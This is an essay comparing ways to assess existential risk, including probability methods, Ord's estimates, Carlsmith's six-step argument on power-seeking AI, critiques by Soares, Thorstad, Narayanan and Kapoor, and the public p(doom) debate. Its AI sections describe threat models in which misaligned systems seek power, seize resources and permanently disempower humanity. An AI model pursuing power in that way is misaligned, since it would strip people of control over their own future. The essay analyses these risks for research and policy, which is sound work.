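# Should existential risk be assessed by probability estimates or by scenarios and deliberative methods?

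## The case for numbers, and Beard, Rowe and Fox's comparison of ten methods

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about how to assess these risks. Some assign each a probability so that governments and funders can compare them. Others distrust such figures and prefer scenario planning, which means working out several different futures in detail and testing decisions against them, or participatory assessment, in which members of the public help to define and weigh the risks. Many researchers use probabilities alongside these other methods.

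The disagreement starts from a gap in the evidence. An insurer can price fire cover by counting past fires, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Their absence is weak evidence of safety, because people can only look back on a history that their ancestors survived, however dangerous it was. Researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow.

Lesser disasters do leave records, but short records can mislead too. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, imagine asteroids of a certain size that hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. About two centuries in three would pass without an impact (0.996^100 ≈ 0.67), and an observer who divided impacts by years after such a century would put the risk at zero. Asteroids that passed close by would give that observer a better basis for an estimate. The risk modeller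 Gordon Woo has proposed using near misses this way for other rare disasters.

### Two notions of probability

On the frequency notion, a probability describes how often an event turns up over many trials. On the subjective or Bayesian notion, it is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly someone believes the event will happen. A Bayesian begins with a prior, the belief held before looking at the evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem. In terms of odds the rule is:

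posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Two people with very different priors will reach similar estimates if they have plenty of evidence. There is very little evidence about extinction, so estimates of its probability depend heavily on the prior.

Human extinction has no relative frequency, as Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, a working paper behind the 2020 comparison. Someone who reasons from related events, such as volcanic eruptions or nuclear near misses, still has to judge how those events bear on extinction. Almost everyone in the field therefore accepts subjective probabilities, though some policymakers, particularly in public health, remain wary of them. A subjective probability need not be arbitrary, because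 whoever states one should give reasons that others can challenge.

### Ord's argument and his estimates

Perhaps the best-known case for putting numbers on these risks comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*. Some readers take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others one in 50, so the phrase loses much of the information in an author's careful estimate. Its meaning also shifts with the stakes. People hear it as permission to stop worrying, which is reasonable when the risk is rain at a picnic but not when it is human extinction. Numbers also help a funder who must choose between guarding against pandemics and guarding against asteroids, and so has to know which danger is bigger and roughly by how much. Ord adds that giving a number exposes an author to correction, and writes that he would "love to be pinned down".

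His own figures cover the next hundred years and count any existential catastrophe, including a collapse or a tyranny from which humanity never recovers. He puts the total risk at about 1 in 6. The largest risk is unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at 1 in 10. He estimates 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and the same for dangers that nobody has yet foreseen. Nuclear war and climate change are 1 in 1,000 each, natural pandemics 1 in 10,000, and an asteroid or comet impact 1 in 1,000,000. Most of these risks could be called "small", even though the figure for engineered pandemics is more than thirty thousand times the figure for an asteroid or comet impact.

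Ord starts his AI estimate from an even chance that machines will outperform people at almost every task within the century, which he takes to be the overall view of experts. His total of 1 in 10 then implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive. He concentrates on a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of AI. It is unclear whether the 1 in 10 covers those.

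Ord asks readers not to treat the figures as objective or precise. He intends them to be the right order of magnitude and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. That margin looks narrow, because rounding to the nearest power of ten can by itself shift a figure by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10), which leaves almost no room for ignorance about the risk. Ord's 1 in 6 estimate also depends on his assumption that humanity will notice the dangers and take serious steps against them, and he would roughly double it if humanity did not.

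Ord argues that his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is closer than it looks to a sceptic's 1 in 100, because it would not take much evidence to move a person from one to the other. Bayes' rule supports this. Moving from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 1 to 9 takes evidence that is eleven times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not, and a couple of good observations can provide that in an ordinary science. Ord also thinks either figure would make AI a global priority. This is a good argument about priorities, but it also implies that the exact figure matters little to the conclusion.

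Four years later, in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed four of the risks but declined to give new numbers, because the old ones were rounded and none had moved far. He judged the climate risk lower, because emissions were no longer following the worst pathway and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He judged nuclear risk higher after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a collapse in funding for arms-control work. For pandemics and AI, he saw both good and bad developments. He was reassured that language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents pursuing their own goals, but he worried about the race between very large companies. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thought that AI improving itself would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though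 he still considered one credible.

Some people dislike the effect a headline figure has on its audience, but the data scientist who wrote The Conversation's *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) thought "1 in 6" was rather well pitched, because 1 in 100 might feel small enough to ignore and 1 in 3 might cause panic or sound like raving. This judgment concerns how persuasive the number is and leaves open whether it is right.

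People do act on such numbers, however. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) discusses Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. The argument is that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation requires an estimate of how much the work would lower the risk, but Ord's table gives only the size of each risk.

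### Ten ways to get a number

Ord's figures are one person's judgement, and another procedure might do better. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, had already objected that no existing estimate of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. Beard and colleagues then reviewed 66 sources with quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, from supervolcanoes to particle physics experiments, and distinguished ten methods that researchers had used or could use.

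Beard, Rowe and Fox judged each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses limited evidence. The second criterion is how well it handles uncertainty, for instance by letting people state how unsure they are and by correcting their biases. Accessibility is whether a small research group has the resources to use the method, and utility is whether the result helps to choose policies and is easy to explain. They rated the methods from Very Low to High by their own informal judgement, and put an asterisk beside ratings they were less sure of.

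| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
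| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation (Delphi, IDEA) | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Analytical arguments use no evidence about any particular danger. In the best-known one, the doomsday argument, a person reasons as if drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live. Such a person is unlikely to be among the first 5%, so future births will probably total no more than nineteen times the births so far. Versions of this reasoning have produced estimates ranging from a chance of extinction below 2.5% within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century. Beard and colleagues would use such arguments only as a source of priors.

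Extrapolation projects the frequency of smaller events onto larger ones. Where the feared event has never happened, a modeller can break it into a chain of steps that have happened and multiply their probabilities. One of the paper's examples concerns laboratories that make influenza viruses more transmissible in order to study them. The chain has two steps: a worker catches the virus, and containment then fails. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) and Fouchier (2015) both applied this model to the same research, but their answers differ by a factor of more than ten million. At least part of the disagreement was over the reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a frequency, since Fouchier held that anyone using old accident records must allow for rising safety standards. A clear formula therefore does not guarantee an objective answer, even for events with a real accident record.

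A fault tree is a more elaborate version of the same idea. The analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. She multiplies the probabilities where several failures must happen together and adds them where any one would be enough, correcting for overlap. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built a fault tree for an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia and, according to Rowe and Beard, got a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year. Rowe and Beard worry that officials will see such a wide range as a sign of ignorance and ignore it, even though an upper bound of 7% a year is itself a reason to pay attention.

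Bayesian networks model how the parts of a system depend on one another. Each node is a variable with a table of its probabilities given the state of the nodes that feed into it, and the program recalculates the chance of disaster whenever new evidence arrives. Beard and colleagues rate the method highly, but they found that nobody had yet used it directly on existential risk, and when evidence is thin the modeller's priors can still determine the result. Adapting an existing large model, such as one of the climate or near-Earth objects, scores highest on quality. It requires expertise in that model and is possible only where such a model exists.

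The other methods collect opinions. A survey asks many people for a probability and usually reports the median, in the hope that errors cancel out. They cancel only if people judge independently, which is doubtful in a small field whose members answer questionnaires at the same conferences. Multiplying medians can also misrepresent respondents' overall estimates. Suppose three respondents put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 1%, 50% and 90%. The two medians multiply to 25%, but multiplying each respondent's own figures gives 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

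Weighted aggregation gives more weight to some people's answers, typically those with a good record on questions whose answers are known. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-run forecasts, became known through this approach. Their accuracy fell markedly for forecasts more than twelve months ahead, and nobody can have a track record on extinctions. When Beard, Rowe and Fox's paper appeared, no superforecaster had tried to forecast one. Superforecasters have since done so in forecasting tournaments, but the results have settled little, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) still describes forecasts of catastrophic AI risk as varying wildly.

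"Enhanced solicitation" is meant to improve the experts' answers instead of only weighting them. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a panel answers a set of questions and a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Panellists with outlying answers have to justify them. The process repeats for two or more rounds, and with luck the estimates converge for good reasons. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) drops the aim of consensus. Participants argue with each other directly, then submit final estimates anonymously, and the organisers combine them.

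An unpublished exercise by David Manheim shows what the extra effort can achieve. He asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they tended to deny that this could happen. Manheim pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not do the same, and got the experts to describe the properties that such a disease would need. Discussing this scenario led them to give useful answers, with a fair amount of agreement. One still thought it impossible but could now say why, arguing that public health measures would always stop the outbreak in time. Beard and colleagues acknowledge that discussion can also do harm. Participants may moderate their views to avoid conflict, or split into opposing camps and grow more extreme, and the choice of participants may determine the answer.

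Prediction markets derive probabilities from prices. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and traders will pay 20 cents for it, the market's probability is about 20%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can profit by buying, which pushes the price towards what well-informed people believe. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect. Nobody can gain by correcting a price that is too low, and a trader who cares only about money should sell at any price above zero, whatever the real danger. Metaculus, a forecasting site that the paper counts as a prediction market, asked users to answer its extinction question "in good faith" because it could never pay out. Robin Hanson's solution is to have people buy and sell places in survival shelters. Another is to bet on near misses that winners would survive, such as a large asteroid passing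 inside the Moon's orbit, but somebody would still have to work out what those near misses imply about extinction.

### What the comparison found

Every method scores Low or worse on at least one criterion, and the three strongest overall (Bayesian networks, adapted models and enhanced solicitation) are all hard for a small group to use. Beard and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on a team's resources and on what the estimate is for. Tonn and Stiefel had wanted to give the results of every method to one expert panel for a final verdict. Beard and colleagues reject this because combining the results would hide the differences that make the methods informative.

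About 45% of all the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to data, models or analytical arguments. One of the AI sources used a fault tree, which organises guesses but still needs someone to supply them. Most AI estimates came from simple surveys, and Beard, Rowe and Fox single out AI as a subject where Delphi or IDEA could replace them. They thought structured deliberation was badly underused across the whole field.

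Beard, Rowe and Fox also complained that weak estimates kept circulating when better ones existed, and that researchers skipped easy improvements. A few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how sure they are, yet few of those who published a personal estimate reported having done any, or even stated their uncertainty. The three researchers attributed this to concern for reputation, since an expert who admits doubt looks less credible, and one who sets out the reasoning gives critics something to attack. As a better model, they pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports use one set of terms for how likely something is and another for confidence in that judgment.

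Beard, Rowe and Fox still support the use of numbers. Some futurists prefer only to map several possible futures, but the three reply that somebody has to set priorities and trade one risk against another, and that both tasks require quantification. They value scenarios and deliberation mainly as aids to a better estimate. Cremer and Kemp give the public a larger role in *Democratising Risk* (2021), where they want to democratise the field's policy recommendations. In 2018, Rowe and Beard had been less strict, writing that only prediction strictly needs a quantified probability. To set priorities, it may be enough to know that one catastrophe is likelier than another, and to coordinate different groups, it may be enough that everyone accepts some upper or lower bound. This earlier position seems more careful, at least for choices where a ranking is enough, though Gowers's calculation about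 lives saved does need a number.

### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and one of the builders of the nuclear fault tree, answered in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He called the comparison excellent and went after something it had set aside. Risk analysts commonly define risk as probability multiplied by severity, as GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis* explains, and the 2020 paper dealt only with probability. Baum's objection is that for an existential catastrophe the two do not come apart. He writes the probability as a product:

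P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

Here P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the probability that the war, if it happens, does enough harm to reach the threshold for an existential catastrophe. For this exchange, that threshold was the collapse of civilisation. To find P₂, an analyst needs a probability distribution over the war's severity and takes the part above the threshold.

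The two factors call for different kinds of research. P₁ depends on crises, false alarms and command systems. P₂ depends on whether survivors could grow food and keep some kind of order, and far less is known about that. If an analyst puts P₁ at 10% for the century and P₂ at 1%, the product is 1 in 1,000, which is also Ord's figure for nuclear war. A colleague who accepts the same P₁ but thinks P₂ is 10% gets 1 in 100. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, either. The formula is also harder to apply when catastrophes unfold at different speeds or several strike at once.

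Baum also re-examined the ten methods and found that the easier ones to use tend to give worse results. Better analysis costs more, and whether it is worth the money depends on the decision. He thinks decision-makers only sometimes need the probability. For example, a government that would fund a cheap safeguard at any plausible level of risk gains nothing from a more exact estimate.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) replied that July in *Existential Risk Assessment* and agreed with most of this. They cautioned that the word "catastrophe" can express a value judgement as well as describe an event, so choosing a severity threshold is not purely technical. They accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease, but argued that the field was doing so poorly that it could easily improve on both at once. They also stressed context, because a figure suited to one purpose may be useless for another. For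 example, Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change includes a probability of human extinction. Stern needed it to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits, but he gave no clear reasoning for the probability.

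## Individual estimates of AI risk and the objections to them

Ord reached his 1 in 10 estimate for AI in only two steps, so a reader who thinks either is wrong has little detail to dispute. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this by breaking the argument into smaller steps and assigning a probability to each.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they could do with power over people. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so a system with a faulty goal might try to take them from humans and keep them, which Carlsmith calls misaligned power-seeking.

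His argument has six steps, all with a deadline of 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have come true, so multiplying the six gives the chance of the whole chain. The last column gives figures that a somewhat more worried reader might choose.

| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | More worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% |
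| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 60% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 80% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 60% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% |

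Carlsmith found step 3 especially hard to judge. Developers select systems that behave well on tests, without directly controlling or understanding the goals inside them, so he expected a fully safe system to be difficult to build. But he expected testing to expose many faults before release, and fear of lawsuits and regulation to make companies cautious. At step 4 he allowed for "warning shots", smaller failures that might prompt people to act in time. Step 5 is a big jump from the $1 trillion of damage in step 4, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

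The total is very sensitive to the inputs. The more worried reader raises no figure by more than 20 percentage points, yet gets a total of about 20%, nearly four times Carlsmith's result. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the steps.

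He published the numbers anyway because, like Ord, he preferred them to vague words. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, written by the people who recruited reviewers for his report, takes the same view. Splitting the argument into steps makes disagreement easier to locate. A reader who thinks the first two steps have already come true can set both to 100% and keep the rest, which gives about 10%. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who reviewed the report, reached 3.5%, partly because he was more hopeful about avoiding large failures at step 4. He also gave step 6 only 80%, since humans might in some cases have been wrong to withhold power from the machines.

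### Does multiplying steps push the answer down?

Another reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called the number "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He worried partly about what Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, named the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any claim a probability close to 100%, so every extra step lowers the product. Five steps at 90% each give 59%, and five at 80% give 33%, even though someone who says 80% thinks each step will probably happen.

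People also find it hard to take the earlier steps as given. Someone judging step 5 should imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite testing, regulation and earlier warnings. In that world, AI is probably hard to make safe and institutions are probably weak, so the chance of further failure should be higher than it seems today. A forecaster who forgets this will assign probabilities that are too low, and so their product will be too low as well.

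Soares used fewer steps. He gave 85% to the arrival of the technology, 95% to safety being the harder path, and 95% to catastrophe after that, which multiply to about 77%. He also thought that survival, rather than disaster, requires many things to go right. If humanity needed six safeguards to hold, each with an 80% chance given that the others had held, it would survive only 26% of the time. Soares and Carlsmith both multiply probabilities, but they disagree about whether a single success along the way is enough to save humanity or a single failure is enough to doom it, and the multiplication can't show which of them is right.

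Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He warned of both biases, and tried shorter versions of the argument and versions worded in terms of things going well. He also noted that some outcomes require a long chain of events, and that a forecaster who compresses the argument into one or two steps may hide how many things have to happen. He conceded that his 5% is a lower bound, because disaster could come by other routes, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out disasters in which people misuse an obedient AI, which Ord's figure may include.

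In an entry to an essay contest run by the Future Fund, another grantmaker, Alex Bates argued that estimates like these are too high. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for a probability at each step of a model based on Carlsmith's, assuming that the technology arrives. For each step, a computer picked one person's answer at random. It multiplied these answers together and repeated the process 5,000 times. Without allowing for uncertainty, the survey implied a risk of 18.7%. The geometric mean of the simulated results was about 1.6%. This kind of average gives very small values more influence than an ordinary average does.

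The gap arises because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. About half of the simulations gave a result below 3%, and around one in twenty gave 50% or more.

A decision-maker probably should not use the 1.6% figure. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 40%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then the ordinary average, 20.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used, gives less than 8%. Bates acknowledged that the ordinary average of the simulations was close to the Future Fund's own, much higher estimate. The simulations also pick answers at random, so they can combine one person's optimism about safety with another's pessimism about control, although a person's views on the two are probably correlated. Bates's findings are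 more useful for setting research priorities. Much of the difference between the safe and dangerous simulations came from whether people could contain a misbehaving system, and the self-described experts were much more pessimistic about this than everyone else.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several critiques of arguments about existential risk, objects to the support Carlsmith gives for his steps, rather than to multiplying their probabilities. He grants that almost any agent could better reach its goals with more power, and says this is as true of toddlers and toads as of superhuman machines. But it doesn't follow that the agent will try to take power from humanity, as Carlsmith's steps 3 and 4 require.

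Thorstad usually argues only that a claim lacks adequate support and leaves readers to decide how probable it is, so his position is hard to compare with Carlsmith's or Soares's. A poorly supported claim may still be true, and a reader who accepts his criticism still needs a prior, which could be one in a million or one in five. But his approach focuses on the reasons for a claim, and multiplying six percentages together can make weak reasons look stronger than they are.

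### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and want governments to ignore such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to using forecasts to justify laws, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies. They argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for extinction by AI.

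People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for estimating AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level machine would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the machine.

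That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that forecasters gave in a large tournament and found the sort of speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might offer. A good record of forecasting elections is little evidence that someone can forecast extinction, and ordinary scoring barely penalises someone who exaggerates the probability of very rare events.

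The last part of their argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts the open release of AI models disadvantages the people and companies that would have used them, and it owes them an explanation. The two argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An expert's feeling that the risk is about 10% would not meet that standard.

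Critics also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and in some circles a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. Carlsmith raised this worry about himself, noting that his friends and colleagues were "heavily selected" for concern about the subject. This selection is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much to lower the estimates. Some people may also have joined the field because the arguments persuaded them.

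Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that everyone in the debate is already making forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. Stating numbers makes such beliefs easier to compare. In her example, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. A worried person puts them at 10% and 80%. After such an attack happens, the sceptic raises the estimate of extinction to one in a thousand, while the worried person raises it only to 10.2%.

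The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, already gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the figure the sceptic started with. Nobody could have caught this error if the sceptic had said "negligible" and then "a bit more worrying". That somewhat supports Hickman's case, but it doesn't show that either starting figure was reasonable.

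Her other evidence is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The combined forecast of an invasion on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. This is good evidence for forecasting, but the question resolved within three months and forecasters could learn from earlier wars and troop build-ups. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. They also accept forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, and Hickman wants to use results on such questions to find out whose view of AI to trust. That seems the most promising part of her reply, provided that skill at predicting AI's progress carries over to predicting whether people can control it.

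Another weakness, which a reader pointed out in a comment below the essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk were high. They answer that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify it first. But that is a principle about government, and someone who thinks the state's first duty is to protect lives could reject it while agreeing with everything they say about forecasting. For an individual, uncertainty can also be a reason to act. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute for AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

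Another reader pointed out that a single probability of disaster includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because a company that wants a useful product has to make it controllable to some degree. A low estimate might therefore mean that the danger is small or that the forecaster expects a lot of work on safety. If a government responded to a low estimate by doing less to prevent disaster, it could make the estimate wrong.

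### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Two people can give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes reporting the amount of evidence separately from the probability. He distinguishes randomness from ignorance (which risk analysts call epistemic uncertainty). He thinks that ignorance dominates in the case of AI, and that probability handles it badly.

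He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? There are three reasonable answers:

- The evidence guarantees one star among six faces, so your *belief* in a star is 1/6.
- Only two faces are certainly not stars, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6.
- One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so you might give its *probability* as 1/3.

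The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three faces you haven't seen. For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and he calculates the probability from the evidence on each side:

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

An expert who says 25% could hold the view [0.25, 0.75, 0], claiming to know everything relevant and finding catastrophe fairly implausible, with a plausibility of 0.25. An expert who holds [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would also say 25%, since 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25. This second expert has almost no evidence either way and cannot rule catastrophe out, so gives it a plausibility of 0.997. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell which view the expert holds, and might want to pay for research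 in one case and for protection in the other.

Some disagreements may also be narrower than they look. In one forecasting study, a sceptical group put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics assigned 0.4995 to safety and left 0.5 uncommitted, while the concerned group assigned 0.0015 to safety and left 0.998 uncommitted. They would then disagree only about the evidence for safety. This is only a mathematical possibility, and he thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that their beliefs about catastrophe differed too.

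The method's conversion to a probability leaves out the size of I, so very little evidence can produce the same 25% as complete knowledge. If an analyst split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would become about 50%. Combining experts' beliefs can also give very different results. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty of safety, it is about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at estimating belief than at estimating probability.

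Lohn's practical advice still holds despite these problems. Policymakers should keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and then ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. When little is known, plausibility will be high, and Lohn expects that this could lead to more aggressive policy.

### The public argument over p(doom)

People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" as shorthand for a personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,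 backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said that current risks are low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026).

Axios explained that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but the public heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one in ten chance of disaster. Lohn's distinction fits this misunderstanding well, because the public mistook a statement that may have reflected mostly ignorance for a measured failure rate.

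Several critics objected to the number itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the 10% figure makes a claim with no supporting data sound scientific and authoritative. She also changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030", which shows how quickly the details of a forecast can get lost. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most people will treat a figure from someone with Hubinger's job title as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought that working in the industry makes people less reliable on the subject. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild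 guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

The numbers also don't all refer to the same event. Some people use "doom" for extinction, others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. When an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said that he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", against 75% that they go "really, really well". In the words quoted in the original report, Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he does not define "badly". In TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, the phrase covers threats to societal systems and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. Scribner gives Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Comparing Amodei's 25% with Hubinger's 10% therefore doesn't show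 that Amodei is the more worried of the two, because they were answering different questions.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) points out that people make predictions to start conversations, attract attention and build reputations as well as to guide decisions. Forecasters are usually held to account by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting, which he finds unsatisfactory when the event is everyone's death. He mentions new AI-generated forecasts that put the near-term risk far lower, but his main complaint would apply even to an accurate number. He tells of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their total might have been exactly right, but they had not seriously considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. A p(doom)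 figure alone has the same defect, because it doesn't show what would go wrong or when anyone could step in, whereas Carlsmith's six steps at least suggest some places to look for this.

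## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and automated forecasts

Surveys and tournaments avoid some of the confusion over p(doom) because the organisers ask many people the same question about a defined event and deadline. The two recurring events are human extinction and a global catastrophe, usually defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive.

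### The survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited around 20,000 people who had recently published in any of six leading AI research outlets to take a survey. The invitation offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%.

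Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction given as the example, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Each respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

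| How likely is it that... | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause this? | 5% | 47% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes this? | 10% | 51% |
| future AI advances cause this within 100 years? | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, raised by a minority who gave very high figures. The median answer to the second question was twice the median answer to the first. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by AI in general. Perhaps naming a route to disaster made it easier to imagine.

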